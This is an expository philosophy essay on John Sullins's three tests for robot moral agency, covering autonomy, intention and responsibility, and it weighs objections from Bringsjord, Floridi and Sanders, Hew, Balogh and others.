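# Autonomy, intentionality and responsibility as criteria for robot moral agency

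## What is a moral agent, and why was the question put to robots?

Robot moral agency is the idea that a robot could do right or wrong on its own account, and so share the praise or blame for its actions with the people who built and ran it. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), the philosopher John P. Sullins defended this idea and proposed three tests. A robot passes if it acts without direct control by its programmers, operators or users, if observers can explain its behaviour only by attributing to it an intention to do good or harm, and if it behaves as though it understood a responsibility to someone else. Sullins did not require the robot to be conscious or a person.

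The paper appeared on pages 23 to 30 of *Ethics in Robotics*, a themed issue of the International Review of Information Ethics published on 1 December 2006. The field was young. According to *The Quest for Roboethics*, its usual name, "roboethics", came from the engineer Gianmarco Veruggio, who wrote the issue's opening article with Fiorella Operto. Other contributors wrote about robots in Japanese manga, a robot dog, and human responsibility for robots that learn. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) pointed out that "ethics in robotics" might mean the ethical systems inside robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, or the ethics of how people treat them. He also proposed a continuum of agency along which robots might gradually advance. Sullins's question bears on all three meanings, because the answer affects who is responsible for a robot's actions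 and what people owe to the robot.

### Agents, patients and persons

A moral agent is something whose actions can be morally right or wrong and which, on most accounts, others can hold responsible for those actions. An ordinary adult who lies to a friend is a moral agent. A moral patient is something that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. An infant is a moral patient because her parents wrong her if they neglect her, even though she does no wrong by keeping them awake. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the two by saying that agents have responsibilities, while patients have rights because harm to them matters. He gives the example of a simple animal, which is a patient but not an agent because it can feel pain but cannot make justified choices.

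An animal may still be an agent in the plain sense that it does things. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* counts both people and dogs as natural agents, but ties moral agency to accountability. An agent is accountable if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish it for what it did.

"Person" is the most ambiguous of these terms. According to Müller, philosophers usually suppose that being a person makes something a responsible agent, and they associate personhood with free will and phenomenal consciousness, which means there is something it is like to be that creature. Lawyers use the word more broadly, counting businesses and states as legal persons because they can have legal rights and duties. A corporation can own a building and pay a fine, and newspapers blame corporations for hiding defects in their products, even though corporations have no feelings.

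The three categories do not always coincide. The adult belongs to all of them, while the infant is a patient but not an agent. The corporation is a person in law and arguably an agent, but a poor candidate for a patient, which is a difficulty for the common assumption, mentioned by Müller as the normal view, that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, accordingly treat whether a machine can do wrong and whether anyone can wrong a machine as separate questions, connected only if one adds an ethical theory that makes agency a condition of moral standing. Sullins did connect them, since he thought a robot that met his requirements would have moral rights as well as responsibilities. But he needed to separate agency from personhood. He granted that the robots of his day were not persons and that the technology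 was unlikely to challenge the notion of personhood for some time, so if only persons could be moral agents, those robots could not have been.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) lists three conditions for responsibility that most analyses share. The agent must have had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, been able to know and consider the likely consequences, and been free to choose how to act. A robot can cause harm, but philosophers disagree about whether it can know what it is doing or choose to do it, and two ambiguous words make the disagreement harder to follow.

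### Two senses of autonomy, and intention as against intentionality

In moral philosophy, autonomy means self-government: an autonomous person acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own and can control her behaviour accordingly. Autonomy comes in degrees. An adult has more of it than a child, and addiction or manipulation can reduce it. Engineers use a less demanding definition, under which a machine is autonomous if it can carry out complex tasks in an unpredictable environment for long periods without human direction. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans its own route around the furniture is autonomous in the engineering sense but not the philosophical one, because it does not decide whether clean floors are worth having.

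Sullins explicitly used "autonomy" in the engineering sense. He required only that the machine be "not under the direct control of any other agent or user", and added that he seriously doubted whether even humans have radical autonomy. This requirement is much weaker than autonomy in the philosophical sense, and a reader who assumes the philosophical sense will think he is claiming far more than he is. Behdadi and Munthe thought the word "autonomy" so likely to mislead that they replaced it with "independence" when they restated another theory of artificial agency.

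The other pair is intention and intentionality. An intention is a purpose to do something, such as a nurse's purpose to relieve a patient's pain. Intentionality, in the philosophy of mind, is the property of being about something. A belief that the kettle is hot is about the kettle, but it is not a purpose to do anything. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who denies that computers can be moral agents, relied on a related distinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, artefacts have intentionality because their functions reflect what designers and users meant them to do, but they are not intentional because they have no mental states and no purposes that arise from a freedom to act.

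One of Sullins's tests, headed "Intentionality", is whether a robot's behaviour seems to show a purpose to do good or harm, so "intention test" describes it better.

### The user, the tool and the victim

Moral thinking about technology usually follows what Sullins called the user, tool and victim model, in which one person uses a tool and the tool affects someone else. If a man injures his neighbour with a hammer, we blame the man. Under this model, a robot is a more complicated tool, and the blame for any harm it causes falls on people, chiefly the user and sometimes the designer.

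The model easily accounts for many robot cases. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (2020) recalled a death reported in 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, where a malfunctioning robotic arm pushed a repairman against a milling machine that crushed him. The man had entered the workspace without following the instructions for shutting down the arm. Explaining the accident requires no theory of robot agency. Dennett observed that machines kill workers every day, and that a Philadelphia newspaper carried this story only because the public imagines that a robot might have a mind and evil intentions.

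Tracing blame back to people can still be hard, even when the machine makes no real decisions. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Over two years in the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors played a part, but so did inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports, and the investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is compatible with the user, tool and victim model, since everyone who shares the blame is human. In 2004 Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that is more damaging to the model. He argued that the less people can control a machine or intervene in what it does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. If he is right, there might be no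 one who deserves all the blame for the harm a machine does.

For Sullins, how well the robots of the early 2000s fit the model depended on who made the decisions. In a telerobot, a remote human operator makes the main ones. NASA's Mars rovers worked this way, as did the Predator drone and an armed ground robot called SWORD, which Sullins thought might be the first robot deployed to give infantry close fire support. These machines did the most dangerous work of any robots then in service, but on his account they raised no question of robot agency, because the humans who made the decisions also did the moral reasoning. He worried that distance from the battlefield might make it easier for operators to decide to kill, but left that issue for later work.

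Sullins found more to discuss in autonomous robots, which make at least some of their major decisions using their own programming. Robot vacuum cleaners and toys were already spreading through homes, though he conceded that a vacuum cleaner's choice of route was of little philosophical interest. He was more interested in robots still being designed, above all those meant to care for the elderly. Such a robot would have to decide for itself how to treat a patient, and Sullins held that its programmers would then be only partly responsible for its actions, much as parents contribute to their grown children's moral decisions without being the sole cause of them.

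A human nurse has moral duties towards patients. Would a robot in the same post have them too? One could say that the situation only seems moral because the robot looks human or has clever software. One could also say that it is partly moral, but that the robot lacks something a full moral agent needs. Sullins argued that such situations are real moral situations and that people should treat them that way. He also expected people to anthropomorphise robots readily. This would quickly bring robots into situations that look moral, but it also gives sceptics a way to explain why they look moral.

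Sullins's main argument against comparing robots to hammers concerned guide dogs. People have bred dogs for human purposes for millennia, so in a broad sense a dog is a technology, and a trained guide dog does what its trainer taught it to do. Yet we praise the dog as well as the trainer. Sullins gave two reasons for thinking the dog deserves this praise. The first is that a thing that performs its function well has a moral value equal to that of the actions it makes possible. The second, which he admitted was more contentious, is that dogs have wants, desires and a well-being of their own, enough to support a claim to moral rights and possibly some "meagre" responsibilities. He conceded that no robot matched a guide dog's mind or soon would, but maintained that some robots already had more in common with the dog than with a hammer.

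The analogy between dogs and robots is weaker than it looks. The argument from function would apply equally to a good hammer used to build a shelter, so it cannot distinguish dogs from tools. The remaining grounds are the dog's wants and well-being, and a vacuum cleaner has neither. Audrey Balogh's *Probing Networked Agency* (2019) attacks the comparison to question whether autonomous robots can bear moral responsibility. Still, the example shows that praise and blame need not be limited to the humans in a chain of action, and Sullins could use that point without claiming that robots are like dogs in other respects.

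### Four positions on robots

Sullins sorted the existing views into four. Daniel Dennett (1997), in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*, held that machines were not yet moral agents but might become so once they could have beliefs about their own beliefs and desires about their own desires. Selmer Bringsjord (2008), in *Ethical robots*, which Sullins cited before its publication, held that robots can never be moral agents because they only do what their programs make them do. His main example was a laboratory robot that either holds or drops a globe. Bernhard Irrgang also held that robots cannot be moral agents, because responsibility requires subjectivity. Joseph Emile Nadeau held that robots would be the first moral agents on Earth. He argued that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, and that only a strictly logical theorem prover does that. Floridi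 and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, held that artificial agents can already be moral agents when described at a suitable level of abstraction.

Nadeau's view is unusual, and Sullins replied in a footnote that anyone trained in logic has a kind of theorem prover running in the mind, so at least some humans would qualify as moral agents. Nadeau and Bringsjord both tie moral agency to freedom, but they reach opposite conclusions about robots because they disagree about whether following a program rules out freedom or makes it possible.

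Floridi and Sanders avoided that dispute by requiring no mental states, an approach they named "mind-less morality". They define a level of abstraction as the set of features an observer chooses to attend to when describing a system. Relative to such a level, something is an agent if it is interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change its state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its states change). Morality is then defined by a threshold on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if some action violates it. The idea is clearest for software whose observable features are numbers, such as a program that sets drug doses, where the threshold is a maximum safe dose. At that level of abstraction, a single dose above the limit makes the program evil, regardless of intent. Animals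 and organisations can qualify as moral agents on the same terms.

Floridi and Sanders use a weaker notion of moral agent than the usual one, because theirs does not require moral responsibility. They compared artificial agents to dogs, which can damage property or save a life during a search and rescue. We hold a dog accountable in the sense that we correct or punish it, though we do not generally consider it morally responsible. Similarly, people can modify or delete a program that behaves badly, even when they cannot identify the human at fault. Johnson and other critics replied that this approach draws attention away from the people who build and deploy the machines, and leaves open who should make amends for the harm. That seems a fair complaint about the practical consequences, but it does not show that the definition is incoherent.

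Part of the disagreement may be about what "moral agent" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers deny that current computers are moral agents if the term implies that they could be morally responsible, and Floridi and Sanders do not say that computers could be. In their review of the debate, Behdadi and Munthe complained that confusion over key concepts makes it unclear which positions really conflict.

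Sullins built on Floridi and Sanders. He kept the level of abstraction and, like them, did not wait for a settled theory of free will or consciousness. But he also required a robot to appear to have intentions and to understand a responsibility, two conditions they had removed. His definition of a moral agent is therefore more demanding than theirs and closer to the ordinary meaning of the term.

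## What are the three tests, and how do they fit together?

Sullins phrased each test as a question. The autonomy test is "Is the robot significantly autonomous?" A robot passes if no programmer, operator or user directly controls it. A telerobot fails, and so does a robot temporarily operated as one. For example, a care robot that usually works alone would fail while a doctor steered it from another building. Sullins said a robot that passes has practical independent agency. If it also succeeds at its goals and tasks, it has what he called effective autonomy.

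The intention test is whether the robot's behaviour is intentional. To pass, the robot must seem to act deliberately and with calculation, and its behaviour must be complex enough that observers have to rely on folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they want and believe. They must have to describe the robot as having a predisposition or intention to do good or harm. Sullins did not ask for proof of real intentions, since he thought nobody could supply it for humans either. A robot would pass, for example, if it kept hiding a patient's alarm button just before she needed it and no one could make sense of this without saying that it meant to hurt her.

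The responsibility test is "Is the robot in a position of responsibility?" To pass, the robot must behave in a way that people can understand only by assuming it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. In Sullins's example, the robot fills a social role that carries duties, and observers have to assume it believes that it must care for its patients. This belief may be only apparent. The robot needs no consciousness, soul or mind, provided that its beliefs, "or programs", move it to act when it faces a moral problem.

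### How the answers combine

A robot that earns three yeses at a reasonable level of abstraction is a moral agent. Sullins also called the tests requirements, and he wrote that a machine less capable than his imagined robot nurse would not be a full moral agent, so he seems to have meant them as necessary as well as sufficient. Let A, I and R stand for passing the autonomy, intention and responsibility tests, and let L be a level of abstraction. His view then comes to this:

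*x* is a full moral agent if and only if there is a reasonable L such that A(*x*, L), I(*x*, L) and R(*x*, L).

The formula is a reconstruction, but it closely follows the article's conclusion, where Sullins wrote that robots are moral agents when there is a reasonable level of abstraction at which we must grant them autonomous intentions and responsibilities. One such level is enough, so a robot can still be a moral agent even if an engineer reading its code sees only a mechanism. The robot must also pass all three tests at the same level, so its defender could not use the user's description to show that it has intentions and the engineer's to show that it is independent.

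Autonomy alone does not make a moral agent. Bacteria, animals, ecosystems, computer viruses and simple artificial-life programs all act without anyone's direct control, but Sullins denied that this makes them responsible for what they do.

Each question calls for a yes or a no, but Sullins treated agency as a matter of degree. He ascribed more agency to machines that are better at achieving their goals, and he called a machine a "robust" moral agent if people can see it as autonomous from many points of view. He thought it logically possible, though unlikely soon, that robots could surpass most humans in autonomy, clarity of intention and sense of responsibility, and so have a higher moral status than ours. Here he followed the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who suggested that engineers copying the human mind could leave out the nasty tendencies that evolution gave us.

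Sullins did not say where on these scales the answer changes from no to yes. Skill is also an odd measure of moral agency, since an incompetent burglar is no less a moral agent than a skilled one.

For machines that work together, Sullins proposed raising the level of abstraction to the group and asking the same questions again. A fleet of hospital robots, for example, might divide the night's rounds among its members, with no single robot deciding which patient comes first. If the fleet missed a patient, the fleet would be the candidate for blame. Sullins compared this to the way we describe groups of people acting together, and he thought his argument also applied to the moral status of corporations. But people who act together usually remain answerable as individuals too, and he did not explain whether the same holds for the robots in a fleet.

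A machine that does not pass all three tests may still deserve moral consideration. Sullins meant that people would need a good reason to destroy it or inhibit its actions, but would not have to treat it as an equal. It would be a moral patient in this limited sense. He was inconsistent about which machines qualify. When discussing the robot nurse, he gave this status to machines with both autonomy and intentionality, but when discussing autonomy, he allowed that one could credibly claim it for things with autonomy alone, including computer viruses. It seems strange that someone would need a justification for deleting a virus from her laptop, even if one would be easy to find.

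Sullins also warned against using these lesser machines as if they were full moral agents. He thought we should treat them in police work and war much as we treat guard dogs. The most important moral decision is whether to own and operate one, and most of the praise or blame belongs to the people who do.

### Why a robot need not be a person

Sullins never defined "person" in the article. He argued against requiring personhood by replying to philosophers who demanded parts of it, such as free will or subjectivity. Bringsjord argued that a programmed robot could not be free and that adding a random element would only replace the program with chance. Sullins answered that culture, education and brain chemistry program people too, so if this argument excluded robots, it would also exclude us. He concluded that robust free will is a distraction. He also rejected Irrgang's demand for subjectivity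 as too restrictive. He asked instead that, at the level where robots and humans deal with one another, the robot show a degree of intentionality and free will comparable to that of the humans.

This is a good reply to anyone who sets robots a standard that people fail to meet. It is weaker against someone who requires an ordinary human capacity, such as remorse. Consciousness is the hardest case for Sullins. We may well doubt that our will is free of all causes, but hardly anyone doubts that they are conscious, so parity gives him a better reason to drop the requirement of free will than that of subjectivity.

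Sullins later defended the point about consciousness in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Information Technology and Moral Values*. The computer scientist David Gelernter had suggested that we have no moral duties towards a machine without consciousness and may use it as we like. Sullins replied that moral agency does not require consciousness, and gave the example that we must accord certain moral rights to animals and to other living and nonliving things around us. A later edition of the entry, with references up to 2018, repeats this reply. But the example concerns moral patients, and a forest could have rights without being able to do wrong.

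Sullins's view that a robot nurse's situation is really moral, rather than an illusion or what he called pseudo-moral, faces a related difficulty. If moral agents need not be persons, there is much less reason to call the situation an illusion, because ascribing duties to a machine is not a mistake merely because it is a machine. It is harder to rule out that the situation is pseudo-moral, meaning that the robot falls short of full moral agency. Sullins went on to describe every machine less capable than his imagined nurse in this way, and by his own tests that included the robots of 2006.

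Sullins could answer that the situation is real because of everyone else in it. He located moral agency in a "web of relations" that includes programmers, builders, marketers, users and other machines, and claimed only that robots can sometimes be fellow agents in that community. A patient who goes without her medicine has certainly been neglected. But she would have been neglected even if the robot were no more of an agent than a hammer, so her neglect cannot show that the robot is an agent.

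### Testing the guide-dog argument

One can set out Sullins's comparison between robots and guide dogs in five steps:

1. Technology is the manipulation of nature to human ends, so a dog that people have bred and trained is a technology.
2. A good guide dog deserves moral praise in its own right, alongside its trainer.
3. The user, tool and victim model therefore does not fit every technology.
4. Some robots already have more in common with a guide dog than with a hammer.
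5. The model may therefore fail to fit those robots too.

The first step depends on a definition of technology so broad that it might include a child whose parents raise her to take over the farm. We couldn't conclude anything about tractors from the fact that she deserves praise.

In the second step, Sullins moves from praising the dog to treating it as possibly responsible for what it does. We praise dogs to train them and because we are fond of them, but accountability also covers blame, and a dog may share the credit for a good outcome without taking much of the blame for a bad one. If a guide dog leads its owner into traffic, the trainers will look for a fault in its training and may retire it, but few people would think the dog had wronged its owner. Sullins himself assigned owners most of the blame for what their guard dogs do.

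The fourth step raises the question of what the robot and the dog share. In the guide-dog passage, Sullins used "autonomy" to mean that the dog has wants, desires and a well-being of its own, but in the autonomy test he used it to mean the absence of direct control. A robot can therefore pass the test without having wants, desires or a well-being. Sullins also pointed to the emotional attachment between guide dogs and people, and quoted a description of the human-animal bond as benefiting both sides. People may feel just as much affection for a robot, but the robot cannot benefit from the bond unless it has a well-being to improve.

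Balogh argued that dogs and robots differ in where their behaviour comes from. Dogs have dispositions before anyone trains them, as the similar behaviour of dogs of one breed suggests, whereas engineers make a machine's nature from the start. Balogh took such an independent nature to be a sign of agency and free will, and concluded that a dog can bear some responsibility and a machine can bear none. One could object that breeders shaped the dog's dispositions and that some robots learn. Balogh answered that breeders only modify biological material they did not design, and that a robot learns in a way its designers laid down. She answered the further objection that natural selection designed the dog by saying that nobody can show that evolution acts with forethought or intent.

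This difference is real, but it probably doesn't matter for responsibility. Suppose doctors had chosen every gene of a woman who grew up to embezzle from her employer. By Balogh's principle, she would not be responsible, because a designer with specific intentions produced her nature. Most of us would still want to know whether she understood what she was doing. The dog's wants and well-being are a better basis for the distinction, at least for deciding whether anyone can wrong it.

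### Five cases

The table applies the tests to five things, most of which Sullins mentioned. "Stated" marks a verdict he gave in 2006, and "inferred" marks one that follows from applying his wording to a case he left open.

| Case | Autonomy test | Intention test | Responsibility test | Full moral agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Yes (stated) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
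| Remotely piloted drone | No (stated) | No, the purpose is the operator's (inferred) | No, the duty is the operator's (inferred) | No (stated) |
| Computer virus | Yes (stated) | Doubtful (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Guide dog | Yes (stated, for animals in general) | Probably yes (inferred) | Arguable (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
| Future robot nurse | Yes, by description (stated) | Yes, by description (stated) | Yes, by description (stated) | Yes (stated) |

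A remotely piloted drone shows why the autonomy test comes first. Its missile strike looks deliberate and calculated, but the pilot does the deliberating. A computer virus is a harder case because it acts without direct control and its effects can look malicious. However, an investigator can usually explain those effects by the purposes of whoever wrote the virus, so she doesn't need to attribute intentions to the virus itself. Even if she did need to, the virus would still fail the responsibility test, because nothing in its behaviour suggests that it has obligations to anyone.

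The guide dog is the hardest case for the three tests. It stops at the kerb and steers its owner around obstacles, and it is hard to describe this behaviour without saying that the dog is looking after her. If that is enough to pass the responsibility test, the dog passes all three tests and is a full moral agent. But Sullins claimed at most meagre responsibilities for guide dogs. To keep the dog below full agency, he would need a more demanding responsibility test, under which the robot nurse must appear to grasp its role in a health care system, not just to be looking after someone. He describes the nurse as having that grasp, but his wording of the responsibility question doesn't require it.

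### Where the text is unclear

Sullins's description of the intention test seems to make the responsibility test unnecessary. He wrote that if a robot acts in a morally harmful or beneficial way, and its actions seem deliberate and calculated, "then the machine is a moral agent". He had earlier made a similar claim about autonomy, that a machine has moral agency when its agency causes moral good or harm, but added in the next paragraph that autonomy is not sufficient. Read literally, these sentences contradict the requirement that a robot pass all three tests.

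They could be reconciled if Sullins used "moral agent" in more than one sense. He insisted on every test in the passages where he qualified the term, writing of "full", "robust" or "responsible" moral agents. Without a qualifier, the term may cover anything whose independent actions do good or harm, which is close to the weak notion in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*.

The same distinction helps reconcile his remarks about the robots of his time. Sullins promised to argue for the moral agency of robots even at the "humble level" of existing technology, and he concluded that modest robots are moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction but not at all of them. Yet he admitted that the robot nurse, his only example of a machine that fully passes, was not available. These remarks are consistent if existing robots were agents in the weak sense and the nurse would be one in the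 full sense. But the weak claim is much less surprising than the article's title suggests, since a robot vacuum that trips someone on the stairs would also count as an agent in that sense.

Sullins also worded the responsibility test in inconsistent ways. His question is whether the robot is *in a position* of responsibility, but in the abstract the robot must *behave* in a way that shows an understanding of responsibility. In the nurse example, its *programming* must be complex enough for it to understand its role. The first two versions can give different results. A pacemaker is in a position of responsibility, since its owner's life depends on it, but it shows no understanding of anything. A passer-by who pulls a child out of a canal shows that she understands a responsibility, though she holds no position. The programming version seems to refer to what goes on inside the robot, while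 the rest of the article relies on how the robot behaves. The abstract's version fits Sullins's argument best.

A smaller problem is that Sullins's phrase "some other moral agent(s)" could exclude patients with advanced dementia. They may no longer be moral agents, but a nurse still has responsibilities to them. Sullins probably did not intend to exclude them, since he later refers simply to the robot's duty to its patients.

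The most serious gap is that Sullins did not define a "reasonable" level of abstraction, though he gave a hint when he explained Floridi and Sanders. He wrote that if we describe people at too low a level, we see only the mechanical operations of their bodies and cannot ascribe agency even to ourselves, but that this is less of a problem at the level of everyday observation and judgement. This is a reason to reject descriptions that are too fine, but he gave no matching reason to reject descriptions that are too coarse. At a coarse enough level, a thermostat appears to want the room warm.

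Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, showed how much can depend on the choice of level by comparing the user's view of an artificial agent with the designer's. They argued that if an agent runs on a table of instructions it cannot modify, the designer's view is enough to distinguish it from a human, so it is not a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They were criticising Floridi and Sanders, but their argument also affects Sullins. A woman visiting her father in a care home may only be able to describe his robot as a devoted nurse, while the engineer who maintains it can trace each action to a line in a table. Under Sullins's rule, the daughter's view is enough if it is reasonable. Sullins needed to explain why her view would be reasonable, given that she would probably change her mind if the engineer showed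 her the table. Whether the tests mistake the appearance of moral agency for the real thing depends largely on that explanation.

Some confusion about the tests comes from how readers define Sullins's terms. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 machines with some ethical theory built into them, explains his "intentionality" as the directedness, or aboutness, of many if not all conscious states, and his "autonomy" as the capacity for self-government. Sullins required neither consciousness nor self-government. A robot without conscious states would probably fail the intentionality test under the survey's definition but might pass it under his.

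### The versions of the article

Sullins came to the subject through artificial life, the attempt to model living things on computers or to create them artificially. In *Ethics and Artificial Life* (2005), published a year before the robot article, he distinguished "dry" artificial life (computer simulations) from "wet" artificial life, which uses biological material as a kind of computer. He expected the wet kind to provide strong evidence for the hypothesis that life is a set of computable functions that any medium can duplicate. But he thought that even modelling life had ethical implications, including the creation of artificial moral agents.

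The text on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, is a later revision. It cites works from as late as 2009 and adds a reply to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had complained that Sullins needlessly complicated the assignment of responsibility. Most of the other changes are small. Sullins now calls the user, tool and victim model "simplistic" instead of "anaemic". In 2006 he called the robot a possible location for moral agency, but in the revision he more cautiously calls it a possible location for "a certain amount of" moral agency. He also cut a remark that telerobots are not moral agents, though he kept the rule that excludes them.

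Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson included the article as chapter 9 of their collection *Machine Ethics* (Cambridge University Press, 2011). The chapter probably follows Sullins's revised text, since its reference list matches the revision's. Balogh cites the chapter's page numbers. In the revision, Sullins left the three questions unchanged. He also kept the sentence in which he calls a machine a moral agent if it seems deliberate, before he applies the responsibility test, and he still did not define a reasonable level of abstraction.

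## How independent of its programmers must a robot be?

Much of the argument over the autonomy test comes from confusing different kinds of independence. Suppose a care robot wakes a patient at night to give her a pill. The robot might be independent of:

- an operator's live control, if nobody was steering it at the time
- its programmers' foresight, if they could not have predicted that it would wake her
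- its programmers' choice of goals, if the robot itself settled that her pills matter more than her sleep
- its own manufacture, if its character, including any ability to reconsider its goals, did not come from people who designed it

A robot may have some of these kinds of independence without the others. If it made decisions at random, nobody could foresee them, but its programmers would still have chosen its purpose. A robot that could reconsider all its original goals might still have that ability only because an engineer built it in.

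Sullins mainly required independence from live control. Under his test, an autonomous robot must use its own programming and not be directly controlled by programmers, but they may have written that programming beforehand. He also wrote that a moral agent must be able to reason and to act on its reasons, described agency in a footnote as self-motivated behaviour directed at goals, and imagined a robotic caregiver balancing its own interests against a patient's. A robot with its own motives and interests would seem to need some independence in its goals, but Sullins did not say, in these remarks or in his test, where the motives must come from.

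Machines can easily operate without live human control. Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, points out that engineers call something an intelligent agent if it goes from sensing to acting without human intervention, and that mousetraps, thermostats and toilet-tank valves all meet this definition. Sullins could accept this, since he did not think autonomy was enough for moral agency. But the autonomy test then excludes little besides remotely controlled machines, so the intention and responsibility tests must exclude everything else that is not a moral agent.

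Some recent writers use a similar notion. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), which proposes criteria for moral agents in the era of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), requires "functional autonomy". This is the practical ability to perform complex moral tasks, maintain ethical objectives and adapt to new situations without constant human oversight. A system could have this ability while pursuing objectives that people gave it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) likewise distinguishes autonomy as a capability from autonomy in the philosophical sense, which also requires a capacity to take moral responsibility for one's actions.

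Whether programmers can predict what a robot will do probably matters little to whether it is a moral agent. A man who knows his wife well may be certain that she will hand in a wallet she has found, and she deserves no less credit for doing so. The serious objections to robot moral agency are that people chose the robot's goals and that people made it.

### Bringsjord's dilemma

Bringsjord's robot PERI holds a globe. Letting go of it represents a morally bad act, and holding on represents a morally good one. As Sullins reports the argument, PERI could surprise its programmers only if they added a random factor. Simon (2020), in *A Lack Intentionality of and Free Will in Robots*, places the demonstration within Bringsjord's claim that we should fear what people may do with robots, not the robots themselves.

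One can set out the dilemma like this:

1. Either PERI's program settles whether it drops the globe, or a random factor does.
2. If the program settles it, PERI does not choose freely, because people wrote the program.
3. If a random factor settles it, PERI does not choose freely, because chance is not choice.
4. So PERI does not choose freely.
5. Only something that chooses freely can be a moral agent.
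6. So PERI is not a moral agent.

Nothing here depends on PERI's having only two options, so the argument would apply to any programmed robot, however capable.

The remark about surprise is mistaken. Programs with no random element often surprise their programmers, because working out what a long program will do can be harder than writing it. A chess program, for example, can beat the person who wrote it. But the dilemma does not depend on the remark. Even if PERI surprised everyone in the laboratory, a program written by people would still have determined what it did.

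Sullins rejected step 2, arguing that upbringing programs us too. If we are moral agents even though other people and things formed our goals, then having such goals does not rule out moral agency. That removes one reason for denying that a robot could be a moral agent, but it gives us no reason to think that any robot is one. Even if Sullins is right about upbringing, PERI is plainly not doing wrong when it lets go of a ball because it was programmed to. Sullins himself said only that he was reluctant to make robust free will a necessary condition. He needed the intention and responsibility tests to make a positive case for robot moral agency.

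Bringsjord's defenders could resist even the modest conclusion by holding that people have a will that neither upbringing nor chance determines. Sullins answered that we may not have such a will, but that will not persuade someone who is confident that we do. Bringsjord's defenders could also deny that upbringing is much like programming. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) imagined a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uncomfortable, begins to question the army's aims and his own, and becomes a peace activist. The story is believable about a man, but Hakli and Mäkelä doubted whether we could even imagine it about a robot. PERI certainly has no means of resisting its program, whereas a child can resist her parents.

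Compatibilists answer the dilemma differently, by rejecting step 2. They hold that someone can be responsible for what she does even if earlier causes determine it, depending on how she comes to choose it. Some ask whether she responds to reasons, and others ask whether she acts on desires that she would endorse on reflection. PERI does neither. A compatibilist can therefore agree with Bringsjord that PERI isn't responsible and leave open whether a better robot could be a moral agent. This explains why PERI isn't responsible better than Bringsjord does, because it doesn't risk implying that humans aren't responsible either.

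### Where do the rules come from?

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf raised the problem of programming without relying on free will when they contrasted the user's view of a machine with its designer's. They ruled out a machine with a fixed table of instructions as a moral agent, and also considered one that can modify its own table. According to Hew, they held that the designer of such a machine keeps some of the moral responsibility.

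A compatibilist can reply that an engineer's knowledge of the table does not change what the robot is. If a neuroscientist could trace each of a nurse's decisions to the firing of her neurons, she might look like a mechanism to him, but we would not excuse her for hitting a patient. The analogy is weak, though, because the engineer wrote the table, whereas the neuroscientist did not create the nurse. The contrast between user and designer therefore seems to matter mainly because it shows who wrote the table.

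Hew's test for moral agency depends only on where a system's rules of behaviour come from. Something supplied the rules of a system S, something supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. A system may have several suppliers at each stage, so there may be several chains to follow. If every chain reaches human beings outside the systems in the chain after a finite number of steps, S is not a moral agent and those humans hold all the responsibility. A mousetrap's chain is very short, since people designed it, built it and set it. Hew offered the test only as a way of ruling machines out, so a system that passed it might still fail to be a moral agent for other reasons.

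Most advanced software is in the same position as the mousetrap. Self-modifying code rewrites itself, but the section that does the rewriting stays as the programmer left it. In evolutionary computing, a program generates many candidate solutions and keeps the best ones, but a person specifies how they grow and which ones survive. A machine that learns changes its rules with experience, but the program that changes them stays fixed. We can therefore think of it as two machines, a fixed one and one that it modifies, and the fixed one traces back to a programmer. Hew therefore went further than Grodzinsky and her colleagues and denied that existing self-modifying machines bear any responsibility.

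A reviewer asked whether human responsibility might dwindle if a person built a machine that built a more sophisticated machine, and so on for many generations. Hew answered that a mousetrap is the same mousetrap however many machines stand between it and a human being, so adding more machines cannot make it praiseworthy or excuse its makers. Hew seems right that distance alone does not transfer responsibility to a machine.

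Hew saw only one promising way for a system to become independent of its programmers, a loop in which it rewrites the rules of whatever supplies its own rules until nobody can trace them to a human. He claimed that no foreseeable technology could do this, but not that it was impossible. He thought neural networks might offer a way to do it, unless human trainers determined the strengths of their connections.

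Adult humans have to pass the test, and Hew ensured that they do by counting a person in her right mind among the suppliers of her own rules, though he gave little argument for this. Presumably she counts because she can reflect on her habits and change them. But she reflects with a brain she did not design, and by standards she first learned from parents and teachers. If reflection is enough to make her a supplier of her own rules, a compatibilist will ask why it would not be enough for a machine that reflected equally well. Hew could answer that some part of the machine always stays fixed, but the same may well be true of us.

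The criterion also depends on what counts as the supplier of a robot's rules. If a robot learns to walk on a beach, its gait depends partly on the sand, whose properties no human supplied, so the gait would come partly from a nonhuman source. Hew avoids this result by treating the learning program as the supplier and experience as something the program uses. But one could also say that children's inherited capacity to learn supplies their rules, while their parents provide only the experience. People would then pass the test for a reason unrelated to reflection.

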